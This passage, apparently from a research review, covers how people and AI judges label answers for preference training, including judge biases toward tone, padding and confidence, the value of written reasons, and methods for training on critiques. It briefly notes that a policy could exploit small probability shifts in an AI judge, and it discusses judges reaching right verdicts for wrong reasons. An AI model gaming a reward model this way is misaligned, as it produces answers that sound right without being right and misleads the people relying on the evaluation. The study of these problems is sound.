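| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.7% | 51.6% | 36.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.2% | 61.7% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 67.9% | 54.6% | 77.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 52.3% | 85.9% | 87.8% |

Comparing worked better than scoring on ordinary pairs but worse on deceptive ones. On the deceptive pairs, scoring's advantage for GPT-4o was only about six pairs out of 319, much smaller than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A stronger judge may therefore get most of the benefits of comparing with little of the risk, at least when the flaw is a failure to follow instructions.

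Judges who chose the worse answer in a comparison had often noticed its flaw. Jeong and colleagues had judges explain their choices and examined 100 wrong ones. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer and then chosen it anyway. This fits the idea that comparing answers changes how much weight judges give to each quality.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) also shows the trade-off. Five AI judges evaluated 403 pairs in which one answer used information about the user appropriately and the other did not. When the judges scored the answers, they ranked 63.0% of the pairs correctly, tied 35.9% and put about 1% in the wrong order. They chose the right answer 89.0% of the time and the wrong one about 11% of the time when they compared the two.

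For 100 such pairs, a developer who discarded ties would get about 64 labels from scores, almost all correct, or 100 labels from comparisons, with 11 mistakes. The larger set might be better for training if the mistakes were random, but it would be worse if they mostly favored confident answers, because the policy would learn to sound confident. The study did not vary the tone of the answers, so it can't show which kind of mistakes these were.

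Scores aren't always so accurate when they do pick a winner. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, but it called a tie in only 3.9% of comparisons. When it picked a winner, its comparisons agreed with the reference labels 81.1% of the time and its scores 75.2%. On pairs where its scores tied but the labels favored one answer, its comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could detect differences between many of the answers it had scored equally.

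The reference labels were general quality scores that came with the dataset, so they may have rewarded tone too. Comparing every pair also takes more computation as the number of answers grows. Landesberg found that scoring did better with four answers per prompt and a fixed computing budget.

Sometimes two answers don't really differ in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two smaller OpenAI models often reversed their choice when they compared the same answers again. Their average scores for those answers had barely differed. Forcing a choice in such cases produces a winner with little evidence that it is better.

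The disadvantage of using scores may also be smaller when the criterion is specific. In Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings, comparisons improved agreement among the human experts most when they judged overall quality and least when they judged the use of color. Factual accuracy is a fairly specific criterion, but we can't tell from this study whether the pattern holds for it.

### Are newer judges harder to sway?

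The models that served as judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study are now old. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five language models from 2026 as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judges compared pairs of answers to math and science questions. Both answers in a pair reached the correct result, but one was clearer. The researchers then padded one of the answers with redundant phrases or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

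All five newer judges overcorrected for padding, sometimes rejecting the better answer because it was padded. They reacted to emotional tone at least as strongly as two judges from 2024 did. Averaged over the padding and tone tests, the five judges' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of this drop may be reasonable, since an angry or fearful explanation can also be less clear.

The study also tested eight models that output a probability for each answer instead of writing a verdict. These were more biased than the 2026 language models. A typical one's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone. On about a fifth of prompts, some irrelevant changes also shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points without changing the winner. A developer who checked only the winners would miss those shifts, but a policy trained to increase the probability could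 exploit them.

All of these tests had judges compare answers, and none used a tone that was simply confident, so they can't show whether 2026 judges would resist confident errors better when scoring answers instead.

The evidence on length is more mixed:

- *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) finds that four AI judges chose the longer summary about 74% of the time when they picked a winner. The winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average, but those words may have added useful information.
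- *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates padding from useful content. Three judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. All of them preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete.
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds almost no preference for length among 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warns that other tasks or instructions could give different results.

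So a developer can't assume that an AI judge favors long answers, or correct for length in the same way for every judge.

### Would a person be fooled by Jupiter?

Seeing both answers to the question about moons could help or mislead an annotator. Answer A's "Probably Saturn" sounds like ordinary caution when read alone, but it may sound evasive next to answer B's flat "Jupiter". An annotator who doesn't notice that B is wrong could choose it because it sounds more confident.

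But the two answers also contradict each other. Someone who saw only B might accept it, while someone who saw both would know that at least one was wrong and might look up the answer. This advantage of comparisons could not appear in Tripathi and colleagues' fixed-quality test with formatting rules, because the rewritten answers kept the same facts. Their variable-quality test didn't test for factual contradictions either, because its answers differed in whether they followed the rules.

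Research on human choices gives reasons to distrust both comparisons and separate judgments. Jeong and colleagues cite experiments in which people comparing complex options relied on superficial features. But separate judgments often depend on whatever is easy to evaluate, as in Hsee's dinnerware study. Someone who knows little about astronomy can evaluate a confident tone much more easily than a claim about moons. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) asks whether either way of judging is reliable.

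A contradiction between two answers helps only if the annotator notices it and checks. Hosking and colleagues' annotators saw two answers to the same prompt, usually from different models, and were told to look up the facts, but they still missed most of the errors in authoritative answers. The two answers may often have made different claims without contradicting each other, as two recipes for the same drink can. A direct contradiction, such as Saturn in one answer and Jupiter in the other, would be easier to notice, but an annotator in a hurry could still choose the answer that sounded more certain.

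## Does asking annotators for written reasons improve their judgments?

Written reasons make a judgment easier to check, but there is little evidence that writing them makes the judgment more accurate. In psychology experiments on other tasks, explaining a choice sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. Nobody seems to have run the direct test, which would be to ask only some annotators for reasons and compare how often each group chose persuasive wrong answers.

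### The case for and against reasons

An annotator can click on an answer without reading it closely, but to explain the choice they have to find something in the answers to write about. In the moons example, someone who starts to write "B correctly names Jupiter" may realize they don't know whether Jupiter is correct. If they write it anyway, a reviewer can check the claim.

Written reasons can also show which quality decided an annotator's choice, and whether annotators are following different rules. Jafari and colleagues needed interviews to find out why the psychiatrists in their study disagreed. A one-sentence explanation with each score might have revealed the cause much sooner.

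People often don't know why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they cited nonexistent differences between the stockings. Similarly, an annotator swayed by a response's confident tone might sincerely write that it is "more accurate", and a reviewer could wrongly assume that the annotator had checked the facts.

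### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Wu tested whether people would explain a choice they had not made. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from a public dataset. After half of their choices, Wu asked them to explain the choice on a new page, which showed only one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four trials per person, 200 in all, this was the answer they had just rejected.

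Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of the 200 trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never did. When they missed it, their explanations were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write. The explanations fell into these groups:

| What the explanation described | Share of trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that were only in the chosen answer |
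| The rejected answer on the page | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one trial, a participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

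Explanations like this one, which defend the rejected answer, are the clearest evidence that people invent reasons, but they made up only about a fifth of the total. A larger group of explanations described the chosen answer, and these may have been people's real reasons, given from memory without rereading the page. Some people may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine participants who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. The sorting of explanations is somewhat uncertain because language models did most of it. Wu checked their work, and a second round of review reclassified 13 explanations.

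The vague explanations are a problem even when nobody swaps anything. "Good response. I like it" gives a reviewer nothing to check.

The design also made the swap hard to notice. Participants no longer saw the two answers together, so they had to remember which one they had picked, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both on the screen. Participants had already made their choices when the swap happened, so the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not an error rate for preference data. Wu studied the effect of wrong labels on reward models separately, by flipping labels on purpose. The experiment shows that people can write plausible reasons for a choice they didn't make, but not that they invent their reasons for real choices. Everyone had to write explanations, and Wu did not score the choices against correct answers, so we also can't tell whether explaining made the choices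 better or worse.

A written reason can at least give an AI judge a record of its choice. Wu had 15 language models choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake. When the models had given their choice without a reason, four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

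### What annotators write

Two large NVIDIA datasets include annotators' reasons for their choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, for which Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons, the average reason has about four sentences and 483 characters. Annotators for a later dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), were asked for only 10 to 50 words. The researchers counted how many reasons contained a word associated with correctness, such as "accurate", "wrong" or "missing".

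| Dataset | Average length in characters | Reasons with a correctness word |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 483 | 67.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 215 | 49.4% |
| Science and math questions | 223 | 62.4% |
| Code | 247 | 55.1% |
| General questions | 228 | 49.4% |
| Languages other than English | 144 | 41.9% |

Longer reasons have more room for any given word, so the higher figure for HelpSteer2-Preference doesn't mean that its annotators cared more about correctness. Science and general questions are a fairer comparison because their reasons are about equally long, and there the difference is what one would hope for. (The original HelpSteer2-Preference paper gives 12.9% for the same list of words. The later count is more plausible, because a language model that read the reasons classified 61.4% of them as discussing correctness or completeness.)

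These figures overstate how often annotators wrote about truth. The list of correctness words includes "informative", "complete" and "understand", which could all be used to describe a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also used the language model to classify the HelpSteer2-Preference reasons more narrowly. It classified 63.7% as discussing how informative the answers were, but only 16.0% as discussing how truthful they were. An annotator who preferred the "Jupiter" answer for its explanation could easily have called it more informative.

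The same analysis found that only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, 0.3% mentioned an authoritative or assertive tone, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or a similar writing style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But people can leave out something that influenced them, as they did with position in the stockings experiment. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators reported fewer factual errors in authoritative answers, which suggests that an annotator influenced by tone would write about accuracy. The annotators had also just rated each answer for correctness, coherence and other listed qualities, so those words were fresh in their minds. To find out whether tone mattered, a developer would have to change the tone of some answers and see whether annotators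 chose differently.

Reviewers can learn more from what annotators mention than from what they leave out. The HelpSteer2-Preference form had no option for a tie, but some annotators wrote that the two answers were equally good, so their recorded preference meant little. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, length should usually have had no direct effect on the choice, but 31.2% of the reasons contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "longer". Some of those annotators probably meant that an answer covered more of what the user needed, but others may have been rewarding length. A reviewer could read their reasons to find out.

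### Can explaining a preference make it worse?

The best-known evidence against asking for reasons is *Thinking too much* (1991), in which Wilson and Schooler compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each of five jams before rating them, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The article reports that the correlation with the experts' ratings was only 0.11 for the students who explained their taste in jam, compared with 0.55 for the others.

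Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons settle on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then give it too much weight. If so, asking for reasons could make annotators more likely to accept persuasive errors, because a persuasive wrong answer often supplies its own reason. An annotator who needs something to write can repeat Answer B's claim that Jupiter's gravity captured more moons, while Answer A, which is correct, gives them much less to repeat.

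In a second study, 243 students judged college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating many attributes makes people's judgments more moderate, so they distinguish less between options. A long rubric might have the same effect.

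The MIT Press Reader article criticizes the jam study. The students lacked trained tasters' vocabulary for flavor, so they may have had trouble expressing what they noticed. They may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written, in case the researchers checked for consistency. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they had to rely on memory. In an early version of the study, people who explained each jam right after tasting it agreed more with the experts, but only five people did this. Annotators can reread an answer as they write, so memory should be less of a problem.

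Even if the result is sound, it may not apply to every kind of judgment. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that giving reasons made people less accurate on an intuitive task and more accurate on an analytic one. Checking a calculation is probably more like the analytic task, while deciding which of two poems is more moving is probably more like the intuitive one. If so, developers should ask for reasons on questions with right answers and be more careful about asking for them on matters of taste. Even when asked for reasons, an annotator who doesn't know which planet has the most moons would still need to look it up, or perhaps read a critique written by an AI.

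### When does having to justify a judgment help?

Knowing that someone will read the reasons may affect annotators as much as writing them does. Psychologists call this accountability, and they distinguish accountability for the outcome of a decision from accountability for the process of reaching it. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reviews earlier research and reports that accountability for outcomes usually has negative side effects, while accountability for the process can improve performance. People who must justify their process use more of the available information, but they also consider irrelevant information more often. The benefit seems limited to tasks in which people deliberately weigh several pieces of information, and it disappears when they judge by recalling similar cases.

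Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit in their own experiments, even where they expected one. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as leg length and the number of spots on their backs. One group also had to explain 20 of their 250 training estimates, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. In the first experiment, with 144 people, toxicity followed a complicated formula that people usually learn by remembering examples. The second, with 110 people, used a simpler weighted sum. On new bugs, those who had given explanations were off by an average of 6.2 points in both experiments, while those who had not were off by 5.5 points in the first and 5.8 in the second. The researchers' analysis of the first experiment favored the view that explaining did not affect accuracy.

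Explaining an estimate did make people less confident in it. That could be useful in annotation, where doubt might lead an annotator to look up Jupiter's moons. The bug experiment couldn't test this, because participants had nothing to look up and had already given their estimates.

Accountability can also make judgments worse, depending on whom people expect to answer to. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that accountability almost always changes how people decide, though not always for the better. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with participants from real advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasize what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

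Annotators' incentives therefore depend largely on what reviewers check. Annotators have good cause to look up the facts if reviewers will too, but if reviewers only check that a written reason sounds sensible, annotators can satisfy them without looking anything up. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines encouraged internet searches but did not allow fact-checking links in the written reasons. Recording those links separately would let reviewers see whether and where an annotator had checked a claim.

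### Using explanations to put ratings on one scale

Reasons can also be useful after annotators have finished, because they could show that annotators agree more than their ratings suggest. Two people may see the same fault but rate it differently. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to recover this agreement in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*. Crowdworkers read an article, a question about it and an answer, usually one written by a language model. They labeled the answer as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all the information, and explained their choice. In one case, several workers pointed out that an answer didn't mention that some sherpas might not return to work, but they disagreed about whether the omission was minor or major.

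The simplest way to turn these labels into numbers is to give each one a fixed score, such as 70 for "missing minor" and 30 for "missing major". Two workers who noticed the same omission but labeled it differently would then be 40 points apart. Wadhwa and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 the label, the explanation, the article and a rubric, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. The rubric deducted 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for major ones, so the same two workers could be as little as 10 points apart, with scores of 70 and 60.

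To test the method, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the workers' judgments. The table shows how many points each method's scores were from the experts' average.

| Method | All labels | "Missing minor" | "Missing major" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score for each label (100, 70, 30 or 0) | 10.1 | 15.1 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 reads the explanation without a rubric | 12.9 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 reads the explanation with the rubric | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.4 |
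| Each label gets the average of GPT-4's rubric scores | 8.4 | 8.7 | 14.1 |

GPT-4 came closest to the experts overall, but only when it had the rubric. The method in the last row did almost as well, even though it gives every "missing minor" answer the same score, about 79, whatever the worker wrote. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from choosing better numbers for the labels rather than from the explanations.

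The explanations were more useful for ranking answers that had the same label, which a fixed score can't do. Among "missing minor" answers, GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts'. Among "missing major" answers, the correlation was only 0.20, but the experts also barely agreed with one another on those answers.

Rescaling did not make the workers agree more. The average correlation between two workers was 0.33 with the original labels and 0.32 with the new scores. Wadhwa and colleagues were not trying to remove real differences of opinion, but the result suggests that different uses of the scale were not the main cause of disagreement.

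The experts scored the workers' judgments, so the test measures how well GPT-4 interpreted the feedback, not whether the feedback was right. The researchers analyzed only completeness and did not train a model on the scores. One advantage is that a developer can change the rubric later and rescore the same explanations, for instance with a larger deduction for false claims that the annotators pointed out.

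## How can a model be trained on written critiques?

Unlike a click or a score, a written critique can't go directly into a loss function. Developers have three main ways to use critiques in training. They can have a model revise its answer using the critique, then train it on the revision. They can train the model to predict the critique, or to give on its first try the answer it would have given after reading one. Or they can train a reward model that writes its own critique before judging an answer.

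Suppose a model answers B to the question about moons and gets the critique "This is wrong. Saturn has more moons, even though Jupiter is larger." In most of the recent experiments, an AI model writes such critiques, often after seeing the correct answer. These experiments show how much a model can learn from well-informed criticism, but human annotators may not write criticism of that quality.

### Revising the answer and training on the revision

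Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, introduced a method that needs no reward model:

1. The model answers the question ("Jupiter").
2. A person writes a critique ("This is wrong. Saturn has more moons").
3. A model reads the question, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions. One might be "Saturn has the most known moons, although Jupiter is larger."
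4. A program keeps the revision that best matches the critique.
5. The developer trains the model to produce that revision from the question alone.

The model learns to write the revision but not the critique that shaped it. The researchers wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts and trained GPT-3 on the revisions. People preferred its new summaries to ones by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% when GPT-3 was trained on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, that difference could be due to chance.

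A larger study got worse results from a small amount of feedback. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), paid annotators wrote 5,000 critiques, each about a summary's most important shortcoming. A model trained on 100 of these critiques did worse than the model that wrote the original summaries. The researchers suspect that the critiques they wrote themselves for the earlier study more often spelled out what a good summary should include.

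With all 5,000 critiques, the trained model beat human-written summaries 31.3% of the time. Training on the unrevised summaries gave 27.3%, and training on ideal summaries that the annotators wrote gave 28.9%. (These figures are lower than the earlier 51% partly because the human summaries were better. People preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' 72% of the time.)

Comparisons worked better than critiques when each was used alone. The annotators had also compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model trained on their choices picked the best of 64 summaries for each post. This method beat every model trained on revisions, though it required far more computation per summary. Combining the two formats worked best. When the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the critique-trained model, people preferred its choice to a human summary 50.8% of the time.

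The researchers also checked how much the critiques improved the revisions, before any training:

| How the model revised | Preferred to the original summary | Fixed the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five revisions | 69.1% | 57.4% |

An even split would be 50%, so about two-thirds of the improvement in the second row (9.4 of 13.9 points) came from just trying again. Even the best revisions left the main complaint unfixed more than 40% of the time. The models were from 2022, and current ones follow instructions much better.

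The method for choosing a revision also matters. The researchers had a language model choose the revision that best incorporated the feedback, and people preferred its choice to a random revision 56% of the time. Always taking the longest revision did better, at 65%. The longest summary may have covered more of the post, or people may have liked the length itself, as the lawyers in JudgmentBench seemed to.

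Neither rule checks whether the revision is true. If an annotator wrongly thinks the answer is Jupiter and criticizes the correct answer, the model will change "Saturn" to "Jupiter", and the program will keep whichever revision makes that change most clearly. The developer then trains the model on a fluent version of the annotator's mistake.

When the right answer is known, a developer can screen out such critiques. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model-written critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a rubric. The rubric is needed because a model may fix its answer even when the critique is vague or irrelevant.

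Irrelevant critiques can be worse for training than generic ones. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) compares models trained on three kinds of model-written critique. On one set of competition math problems, the model trained on specific critiques got 31.7% right, compared with 26.7% for generic critiques and 18.3% for irrelevant ones.

### Are the critiques people prefer the most useful?

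A developer who uses model-written critiques needs a way to tell which are good. Asking which of two critiques is better can favor one that is persuasive but wrong, a problem that also arises when comparing answers. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, instead judged a critique by the revisions it led to. A model wrote five revisions from each critique, and an AI judge compared each one with the original answer. The critique's utility was the share of revisions that the judge preferred, with ties counting as half. If the judge rates three revisions better than the original, one equal and one worse, the utility is 0.7.

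The researchers trained one critic model to write critiques with high utility and another to write critiques that an AI judge preferred. People then evaluated critiques of 200 answers and the revisions based on those critiques. The table shows the utility-trained critic's lead over three others, which is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

| Compared with | Lead on critiques | Lead on revisions |
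|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 31.0 points | 22.5 points |
| A much larger model without this training | 50.5 points | 19.5 points |
| The critic trained on preferred critiques | 8.5 points | 20.5 points |

People liked the preference-trained critic's critiques far more than those of the other two rivals, but the resulting revisions were no better. For ordinary dialog and question answering, people even preferred its critiques to those of the utility-trained critic. Yu and colleagues found that its critiques were often richer and more thorough, but made vague suggestions and sometimes criticized the wrong thing.

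The difference also appeared on TruthfulQA, whose questions have known answers and are designed to elicit common misconceptions. The models' first answers were right 49.1% of the time. After revision, accuracy was 59.6% with the utility-trained critic, 50.7% with the preference-trained one, and 54.3% with the same critic before either kind of training. Utility training also beat preference training with the other four critic models in the study.

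Utility has a similar weakness, however, because someone still has to judge the revisions. If a critique leads the model to change "Saturn" to "Jupiter", a judge who mistakenly thinks Jupiter is correct will give that critique the highest score.

### Learning to answer without the critique

Chatbot users want a good first answer and usually won't write a critique to get a better one. Reinforcement learning over a whole conversation doesn't necessarily improve the first answer, since the model may learn to correct mistakes after criticism without getting better at avoiding them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two ways to improve the first answer.

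In self-distillation, the model answers a question $x$, reads a critique and answers again. Training then changes how likely the second answer, $y_1$, is when the model sees only the question. The size and direction of the change depend on

$$A = R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0$$

where $R(y_1)$ is the second answer's reward and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the model's first answers to that question. Suppose the model tries the moons question four times and says "Saturn" once, so $\bar{R}_0$ is 0.25. A second answer of "Saturn" gets a weight of 0.75, and training makes it more likely as a first answer. If the model sticks with "Jupiter", the weight is −0.25 and training makes that answer less likely.

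Subtracting the average reward of the second answers would be more common, but it often leaves the model nothing to learn from. If critiques make second answers right 95% of the time, all the answers will be right in about two-thirds of groups of eight. Each reward in those groups then equals the average, so every weight is zero, even if most of the first answers were wrong.

In feedback modeling, the model learns to predict the critique $c$ from the question and its own answer $y$, with the loss

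$$L = -\ln \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

Training adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning. Given the question and the answer "Jupiter", the model learns to predict the critique "This is wrong. Saturn has more moons." The model can learn from critiques even when every attempt fails, though they don't directly teach it to say "Saturn". If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the other 99 all get the same reward for correctness, while each critique can describe a different mistake. The model can also critique its own answers later and use the critiques to revise them.

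Qwen3-235B wrote all the critiques, and the learner was Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The table shows the quality of the learner's first answers, which it wrote without a critique. An AI judge scored the stories.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
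| Math problems (MATH500) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Harder math (AIME24) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Story writing, out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were largest on the puzzles, where reinforcement learning alone can get stuck. In some cases the model had learned to claim that every problem was impossible, and critiques helped it stop. Since the puzzles and math problems have known answers, the model can't have improved on them just by becoming more persuasive, but that remains possible for the stories.

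Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked much worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But a critic 30 times the learner's size can also pass on knowledge that the learner lacks and an annotator may lack too.

The wording of a critique can matter as much as its accuracy. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, used a form of self-distillation that gives feedback on every token (a word or part of a word). A copy of the model that has seen the critique rereads the original answer. The signal for the token $y_t$ is

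$$A_t = \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the probability of "Jupiter" is 60% without the critique and 3% with it, the signal is −3.0, a strong push away from that word. Tokens that the critique doesn't affect get a signal near zero.

Researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 282 math problems in three ways and tested it on 30 others. The model reached 19.7% accuracy when trained with only a reward for correct answers, 30.6% with full reference solutions, and 35.8% with step-by-step critiques of its own work. A larger model wrote the critiques after seeing the reference solutions. The researchers tested the model on the same 30 problems at several points in training and reported the best result, so all three figures are probably too high.

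The critic had to quote each correct step word for word. When it wrote only "This step is correct", training made the model less likely to repeat the step. The copy of the model that read this critique no longer had the step's exact words in its input, so it favored other wording, and the method treated the difference as a fault. A human annotator would naturally write "this part is fine", so this method could penalize steps the annotator had praised.

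### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A developer can use critiques to train the judge instead of changing the policy directly. A generative reward model reads a question and two answers, writes a critique, and then chooses an answer. For the moons question, it might write "B names the wrong planet" and choose A. The usual training method rewards it when its choice matches the annotator's, regardless of the critique's content.

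With only two options, a bad reason often leads to the right choice. A judge might choose A because it sensibly advises checking a recent source. That choice earns the same reward as one made by noticing that B's answer, Jupiter, is wrong, but the same reasoning will lead the judge to choose a cautious answer the next time one is wrong.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by checking model critiques against the human critiques in HelpSteer3-Preference. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as the annotators, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In math, models rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because a numerical answer is hard to guess.

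In one of the paper's examples, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge wrote that both were factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human critic also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the king's weakness.

A critique counts as "flawed" here if an AI model found that its main points didn't sufficiently match the human's. A critique that gave a different but equally good reason would also count as flawed, so the true rates may be lower.

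Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke human critiques from the same dataset into separate reasons and counted how many of those reasons each of 19 models could find. Each model could list five reasons, and even the best found only about 40% of the human ones. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with people's choices at similar rates, but o3-mini's score for finding the reasons was almost 50% lower.

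In one case, a user asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the same answer as the human expert. The expert and o3 identified that the rejected answer broke the limit and never named the product. But o3-mini cited the chosen answer's emoji and its description of its own ads as under 100 characters, a claim that a wrong answer could easily include.

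The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model hides its real goals during training. Nothing in the study suggests that o3-mini was trying to deceive anyone.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Both groups changed the training reward so that a right choice earns more when the reasons also match a person's. In the version by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a wrong choice earns 0 and a right choice earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique matches the human's. A critique matches if its F1 score, which measures overlap with the human's main points, is above 0.5. If the human makes two main points, the judge makes three, and they share one, the F1 score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, so the judge gets no bonus.

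The human critiques were hard to replace because models judged other critiques less accurately without them. On 49 examples that the researchers labeled themselves, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time when asked directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%.

Since few datasets include human critiques, the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without one. With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% when trained on choices alone. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

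The difference was larger when the judges chose among several answers to programming problems, where automatic tests checked which answers were correct. A single answer from the policy was correct 77.1% of the time.

| Answers to choose from | Judge trained on choices alone | Judge trained with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

When there were more answers to choose from, the first judge did slightly worse than random selection, while the second improved steadily. The second judge's critiques used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, while the first judge favored "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful".

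The researchers then trained a policy with each judge. Four AI judges preferred the policy trained with the bonus in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%, and the rest were ties. The policy trained with the bonus gave shorter answers, so length doesn't explain the preference, but no one checked the answers for factual errors.

Wang, Liu and colleagues train a judge by multiplying the score for its reasons by the score for its choice, so a right choice with no matching reasons scores zero. Their judge recovered 37% of human reasons, while one trained on choices alone recovered 25%, less than before that training. Their judge also beat the one trained on choices alone by 3 and 7 percentage points on two benchmarks.

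Both methods treat the human critique as correct. If the annotator wrote "A dodges the question. B answers it and explains why", a judge would earn the full bonus for choosing the Jupiter answer and praising its explanation. A written reason may also leave out what swayed the annotator, and then the judge learns to copy the stated reason.

### How much does a single score leave out?

These methods collect a detailed critique and then reduce it to one number. A judge that missed the factual error may get the same score as one that misdescribed it, and the score doesn't show what to fix. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep more of the detail. They used 60,000 pairs of answers. 12,000 pairs had human critiques, and the rest had only a recorded choice.

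Their method trains a helper model to list the points that a good critique should cover. A language model first extracts such lists from the human critiques, and the helper learns to write similar lists for new pairs. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

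For the moons question, the list might have three points: B names the wrong planet, A is correct, and A could be more direct. A critique that gets the first point right, omits the second and misstates the third scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. As before, the score counts only if the judge chose the right answer. If the judge chose the wrong answer in every attempt, it sees the list and the marks for one attempt, then tries again without being told which answer is right.

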